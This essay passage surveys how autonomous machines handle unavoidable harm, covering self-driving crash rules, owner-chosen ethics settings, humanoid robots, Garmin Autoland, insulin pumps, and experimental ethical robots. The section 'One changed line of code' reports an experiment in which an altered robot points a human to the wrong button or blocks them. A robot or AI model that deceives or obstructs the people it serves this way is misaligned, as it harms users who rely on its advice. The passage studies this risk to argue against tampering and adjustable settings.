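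In other cases the proposal gives no answer. Two people might run into the road from opposite sides, both against the signal, when the car can avoid only one. Or nobody might have broken a duty. Gerdes accepts that mechanical failures, falling trees and sinkholes can cause such collisions. If the brakes fail on a hill, with a pedestrian crossing legally ahead and a cyclist riding legally alongside, the car owes both the same care and must not bring either into the crash. The engineers still have to choose a default, such as staying in lane.

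The German commission also protects uninvolved people, but it may define them differently. Its ninth rule forbids those who help to create "mobility risks" from sacrificing those who don't. A pedestrian on the pavement probably counts as uninvolved. An oncoming driver helps to create those risks just by driving, so the rule might not protect that driver. Gerdes, however, would protect anyone who was obeying the law. A regulator adopting the principle would have to choose between these definitions.

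Despite these gaps, the proposal gives engineers more guidance than the human-driver standard does. It also covers what are likely to be the most common crashes, in which one person makes a mistake while everyone else follows the rules. Gerdes's suggestion that people who follow the rules have nothing to fear from automated vehicles is its weakest promise, because a car can follow every rule and still fail to detect somebody.

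### Settings chosen by owners

In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that letting owners, rather than the law, decide how their cars weigh risks would leave everyone worse off, including the owners. Each owner would have a reason to put their own passengers first, so everyone would have to share the road with cars set that way.

The invented figures below show how this could happen. Two groups of a million owners each choose between a setting that minimises total harm and one that puts passengers first.

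| Group A's setting | Group B's setting | Deaths in group A | Deaths in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | Least total harm | 40 | 40 |
| Passengers first | Least total harm | 30 | 70 |
| Least total harm | Passengers first | 70 | 30 |
| Passengers first | Passengers first | 60 | 60 |

Each group has ten fewer deaths if it chooses passengers first, whatever the other group does. But if both groups choose this way, each has 60 deaths instead of the 40 it would have if both minimised harm. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a compulsory setting solves it by preventing either group from choosing the selfish option. Bonnefon's surveys suggest that many owners would choose passengers first.

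The argument depends on owners endangering one another to a similar degree. Someone who drives a heavy car and rarely walks might be safest if every car put its passengers first. A compulsory rule would then make that person worse off, and its defenders would have to appeal to fairness rather than to everyone's self-interest. The fairness case is easy to make for cyclists and pedestrians, who have no setting to choose and would bear much of the extra risk from cars that put passengers first.

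The main argument for letting owners choose is personal autonomy. The BMVI report describes a driver on a mountain road who sees children ahead and can either drive off the cliff or risk killing them. The driver of an ordinary car decides whether to accept death, but in an automated car a programmer has already made that decision. Even if the decision is morally correct, the driver didn't make it. The commission feared that people would no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death, and that the state might become paternalistic by prescribing the correct choice. It did not propose owner settings, but they would return some of the choice to owners.

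Autonomy is a much stronger argument for letting car owners accept extra danger to protect strangers than for letting them put strangers in extra danger, because the strangers have not agreed to it. The law could therefore set a minimum level of protection for people outside the car and let owners choose to give them more. The European rule already appears to prohibit settings that put passengers first, but not settings that give people outside the car more than the minimum protection. The German commission's position is also compatible with this approach, since the commission opposed requiring people to sacrifice themselves but did not object to their volunteering.

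Even a generous setting would need limits, because an owner can accept a risk for themselves but not for a friend. The car would have to return to the shared rule whenever it carried anybody else. Driverless taxis have no owner on board, and although passengers could choose a setting at the start of each ride, most would probably keep the default chosen by the company.

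## Robots, aircraft and medical devices

The rules for driverless cars rely on a car's ability to stop within seconds and stay stopped for hours, even in a bad spot. Some other narrow autonomous systems can stop more safely than a car, but others hurt somebody if they stop. If designers can avoid weighing harms only when a machine can stop safely, an aircraft or an insulin pump might need an explicit ethical procedure more than a car does.

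### From a factory arm to a humanoid

A factory arm that welds or stacks boxes is the easiest case. It stays in one place, and a sensor stops it when somebody comes too close. If the arm takes half a second to stop and people walk at 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 0.8 metres before it stops, so the sensor has to detect people at least that far outside the arm's reach. A needless stop loses some production but endangers nobody, so engineers can make the sensor very sensitive.

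Stopping can still be wrong for a robot arm that has pinned somebody against a wall, or that would drop a heavy part if it lost power. Engineers deal with these cases by fitting brakes and a control that lets rescuers move the arm by hand, so the arm never has to compare one person's risk with another's.

A two-legged robot is harder to stop. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* explains that humanoids need continuous active control to balance, so cutting the power can make them fall. A 1.7-metre humanoid that toppled like a rigid pole, starting five degrees from upright, would hit the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at about 25 km/h. A real robot would bend at the joints, but anyone beside it would still have very little time to move.

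A better way for a humanoid robot to stop is to crouch or sit down before switching off its motors. This takes a few seconds and works only while the robot still has power and balance. Once it is falling, its software might be able to steer the fall, and with one person on its left and two on its right, that would involve much the same choice as steering a swerving car. A simpler solution is to keep everyone at least the robot's height away while it is standing. That makes the humanoid almost as easy to handle as the factory arm, but it defeats much of the purpose of building one, which is to work beside people in places designed for people.

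International standards do not yet settle how robots that need active control to stay upright should stop. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is preparing a standard for industrial robots of this kind, but in June 2026 it was still a committee draft. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should not be ready before mid-2028. Until then, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, companies that use two-legged robots bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls.

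*Standards and Regulations*, an overview on the trade site Robot Today, reports that only China has a complete national standard for humanoid robots. It also says that the Chinese standard certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American practice certifies the workspace. Certifying the workspace is safer for now, because it is much easier for an inspector to measure the distance between a robot and a walkway than to test how the robot's software would choose where to fall.

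### An aircraft that lands itself

An aeroplane cannot stop safely until it has landed, which takes minutes. Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft that takes full control and lands without human input. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* (2025) explains that Autoland also activates by itself if the pilot becomes unresponsive, for example from lack of oxygen.

Its first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers. News reports give this sequence:

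1. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks, according to Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025).
2. A separate emergency mode automatically began a descent towards thicker air.
3. Autoland took control, selected an airport near Denver and told air traffic control that it was going to land there.
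4. It flew the approach, landed and stopped on the runway. Nobody was hurt.

The pilots were conscious throughout, and Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that they chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it because flying conditions were complex. Unlike in a level 3 car, where the driver takes over from the machine, the machine took over from people who were already paying attention and had minutes to correct it. The landing is therefore good evidence that the sequence works, but weaker evidence of how safe it would be with nobody on board able to fly.

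Autoland also made a harmless mistake. Its radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle News' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, although both pilots were well. A false report, which leads controllers to take some needless precautions, is better than a missing one, which could leave them waiting for a pilot who cannot answer.

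The aircraft did not need to weigh anyone's life to do any of this. Reaching a suitable runway is best for the people on board and for those below, so designers can give the system a ranking of airports, as they could give a car a ranking of stopping places. Some risk still shifts to other pilots, who have to keep clear. The choice would be much harder for an aircraft that had lost all its engines over a city and had to come down on a road or a park.

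Small drones can usually avoid ethical tradeoffs more easily. If a drone loses its radio link, a typical procedure is to wait briefly for the signal, then fly back to the take-off point and land, or land where it is if the battery is nearly empty. Landing where it is could bring it down on a crowd, but before take-off, when there is plenty of time to think, the operator can prevent this by choosing a route that avoids crowds.

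### Two ways for an insulin pump to do harm

An automated insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin all day to treat diabetes. Every few minutes it receives a glucose reading from a sensor and adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can lower the wearer's glucose until they have a seizure or lose consciousness. Too little lets glucose and acids build up in the blood. Either can kill, so neither delivering insulin nor suspending it is always safe.

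However, suspending insulin for a short time is fairly safe. Suppose a pump delivers 0.8 units an hour, and each unit lowers the wearer's glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, where a healthy level before a meal is about 5. If the sensor wrongly indicates that glucose is dropping fast and the pump suspends insulin for an hour, glucose ends up about 2 higher than it should be, which is usually a minor problem. If the pump stays off for an eight-hour night, glucose rises by 16 by the same calculation, to about four times the healthy level. But if glucose really is dropping fast and the pump keeps delivering insulin, the wearer could be unconscious within the hour.

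These figures are invented, but they suggest that the pump should by default suspend insulin promptly, sound an alarm, and return to a modest preset dose after a limited time if nobody responds. The time limit matters because the wearer may sleep through the alarm.

The pump has no permanent safe state, but it makes no ethical tradeoff between people because both dangers fall on the wearer. The wearer and a doctor can therefore decide how cautious it should be about each danger. A car owner who adjusted how the car balances the safety of passengers and cyclists would be choosing for strangers. The lack of a safe state makes a machine harder to design, but it creates an ethical tradeoff only if the risks fall on different people.

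### A robot that rescues other robots

All these machines can manage with defaults that their designers choose in advance. A few researchers have instead built robots with explicit ethical procedures. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot the task of keeping a person out of a hole. The robot simulates each action it could take and rates the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their illustration, the person is walking towards the hole and the robot has four options:

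| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves forward and to the right, colliding at low speed to prevent a fall.

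In the experiments, small wheeled robots stood in for people, and the hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square. Every half second, the rescuer simulated about 30 possible actions over the next ten seconds. When it was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When another robot headed for the hole, the rescuer drove into its path and diverted it in every run.

Winfield and his colleagues then sent two robots towards the hole at once in 33 runs. The rescuer saved at least one in about 58% of the runs and both in 9%, but it saved neither in about 14 runs. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) explains that the rescuer could change its decision every half second and often switched back and forth between the two. In one run it could easily have reached one of the robots but still lost both. It succeeded as often as it did only because small differences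 in starting times and positions made one robot appear to be in danger first.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but left it out because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. That is understandable in a laboratory, but in a product, leaving out the rule would amount to a policy of saving nobody in about four emergencies out of ten. Across the 33 runs, the rescuer saved about 22 of the 66 robots. If it had stuck with one robot in each run, and had been as reliable as it was when only one needed rescue, it would have saved at least 33.

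The experiments therefore give some support to both explicit procedures and defaults. When one robot was in danger, comparing outcomes worked far better than standing still, which would not have saved it. When two were in equal danger, choosing one arbitrarily would have worked better than repeatedly comparing them. The conditions were also favorable, since an overhead tracking system supplied every robot's position and a laptop ran the simulations.

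*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a formal check on a model of this kind of software. The check confirmed that the model chooses actions that keep people from harm whenever it can. But somebody has to supply the model's ethical priorities. This kind of verification can show that a machine follows its priorities, not whether they are the right ones.

### A patient who refuses a dose

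The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson gave a humanoid robot a less urgent task, which they describe in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. The robot brings a patient medication, gives reminders, and emails an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient's refusal becomes too risky. It has to balance its duties to prevent harm, provide the medicine's benefit and respect the patient's choice.

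*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) explains the method. The software gives each action a whole-number score on each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. To compare two actions, it subtracts one action's scores from the other's. The scores below are invented examples for a patient who has put off a painkiller twice and will soon be in considerable pain.

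| Duty | Alert the overseer | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Provide benefit | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect the patient's choice | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The robot applies a principle rather than simply adding up the differences. It challenges a refusal if accepting the refusal would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Accepting this refusal would fail to prevent harm, so the robot sends the alert. When the patient first said "later", no harm was close and little benefit was at stake, so the robot would have accepted the delay.

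A learning program derived the principle from cases in which people had already judged the right answer, and the Andersons finalized it before the robot was put into use. But the scores depend on what the overseer enters, including how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. Suppose harm rises evenly to a level of 2, and the robot sends an alert when it reaches 1. If the overseer enters four hours for the full harm, the robot accepts the patient's refusal for two hours before sending the alert, and if the overseer enters eight, it waits four. A cautious doctor can therefore shorten the time for which the robot accepts a refusal without considering how much weight the refusal should have.

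The Andersons tested principles derived in this way on five ethicists, who each answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the software in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This is encouraging but slightly overstates how well the method works, because about 60% of the questions came from the cases used in training, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed in 85% of their answers. They disagreed with the software most often about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment.

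Anderson and Anderson think that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. That restriction would exclude most trolley-case crashes but allow a reminder robot, because the stakes are usually modest and a person makes the final decision. The robot's explicit procedure mainly determines when to hand over to that person.

*Building a Companion* (2026) describes ElliQ, a tabletop home robot that can track medications and notify a caregiver if its user feels unwell. Its designers have also set fixed limits, so it cannot manage the user's money even if asked.

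### One changed line of code

The same ability to predict what people will do can also be misused. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had two small humanoid robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player must guess which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for a human player and walked to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other knew the answer and could point to a button, walk to one or do nothing.

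An earlier version of the paper, by Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), gives the formulas. The software calculates how good each outcome would be for the human, *q*h, and for the robot, *q*e. Changing the single line that combines these values produces three different robots:

| Version | Value it maximises | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
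| Ethical | *q*h | Does nothing | Points to the right one |
| Competitive | *q*e | Takes the right button and blocks the human | Takes the right button |
| Aggressive | −*q*h | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits its customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or hackers could alter a whole fleet of cars. Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots in the 2016 version of their paper, but in the 2018 version they concluded that the danger of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

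The experiment shows how much damage someone with access to the code can do. It provides no evidence that the ethical version made poor decisions or would have turned aggressive without human interference. Systems without explicit ethical procedures are also vulnerable to tampering. Someone could make a car prefer collisions by putting a minus sign in front of the safety term in an ordinary planner, or could delete a braking rule.

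Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack any robot, but argue that a robot with explicit ethics is easier to turn into a weapon because its behaviour depends on a few rules. Their argument is more convincing for a care robot than for a car. A care robot that can predict when a patient will trust its advice can also mislead that patient, whereas a car's planner has to predict where pedestrians will walk whether or not it weighs their risks fairly.

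The experiment is most directly an argument against ethics settings that users can change, and Vanderelst and Winfield advise manufacturers to leave these out. They also suggest that a robot could check its ethical rules with a secure server and run without them if the check fails. Such a robot would still need a default response good enough to rely on. In either kind of machine, an emergency brake on separate hardware that the scoring software could not overrule would limit the damage from a changed line of code.

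### When a machine can afford to defer

A machine defers when it stops or asks a person instead of weighing the harms itself. Whether deferring works depends on whether the machine has a safe state, how much time it has, whether it can reach a person, and how much harm the delay causes.

| Machine | Safe state | Time available | Person who can help | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Stopped | Hours | Technician | Lost production |
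| Humanoid, standing | Crouched or seated | Seconds | Nearby worker | Unfinished work |
| Humanoid, falling | None | About a second | Nobody | Injury |
| Aircraft after losing cabin pressure | On a runway | Minutes | Pilot or controller | Grows with time in the air |
| Insulin pump | Suspended, briefly | Minutes to hours | Wearer, if awake | Grows with time |
| Medication robot | Standing by | Usually hours | Nurse or doctor | Depends on the medicine |

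Time can make up for the lack of an immediate safe state, as it did for the aircraft, which had several minutes and a runway within reach. It also affects how a machine should call for help. Email is a reasonable way to alert someone about a painkiller that can wait two hours, but a poor way if the patient needs a medicine within ten minutes. The falling humanoid has none of the four advantages, so its designers have to protect people in advance by limiting where it works and how close anyone may come.

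Deferring also has a limit that is easier to see in the two experimental robots than in cars. A car's own movement is usually the main danger, so stopping removes most of it. The hole and the missed dose would be just as dangerous if the robot were switched off. A machine whose job is to protect people from a danger it doesn't cause cannot treat stopping as its safe response. It needs either a person who can take over in time or a procedure for deciding when to step in.
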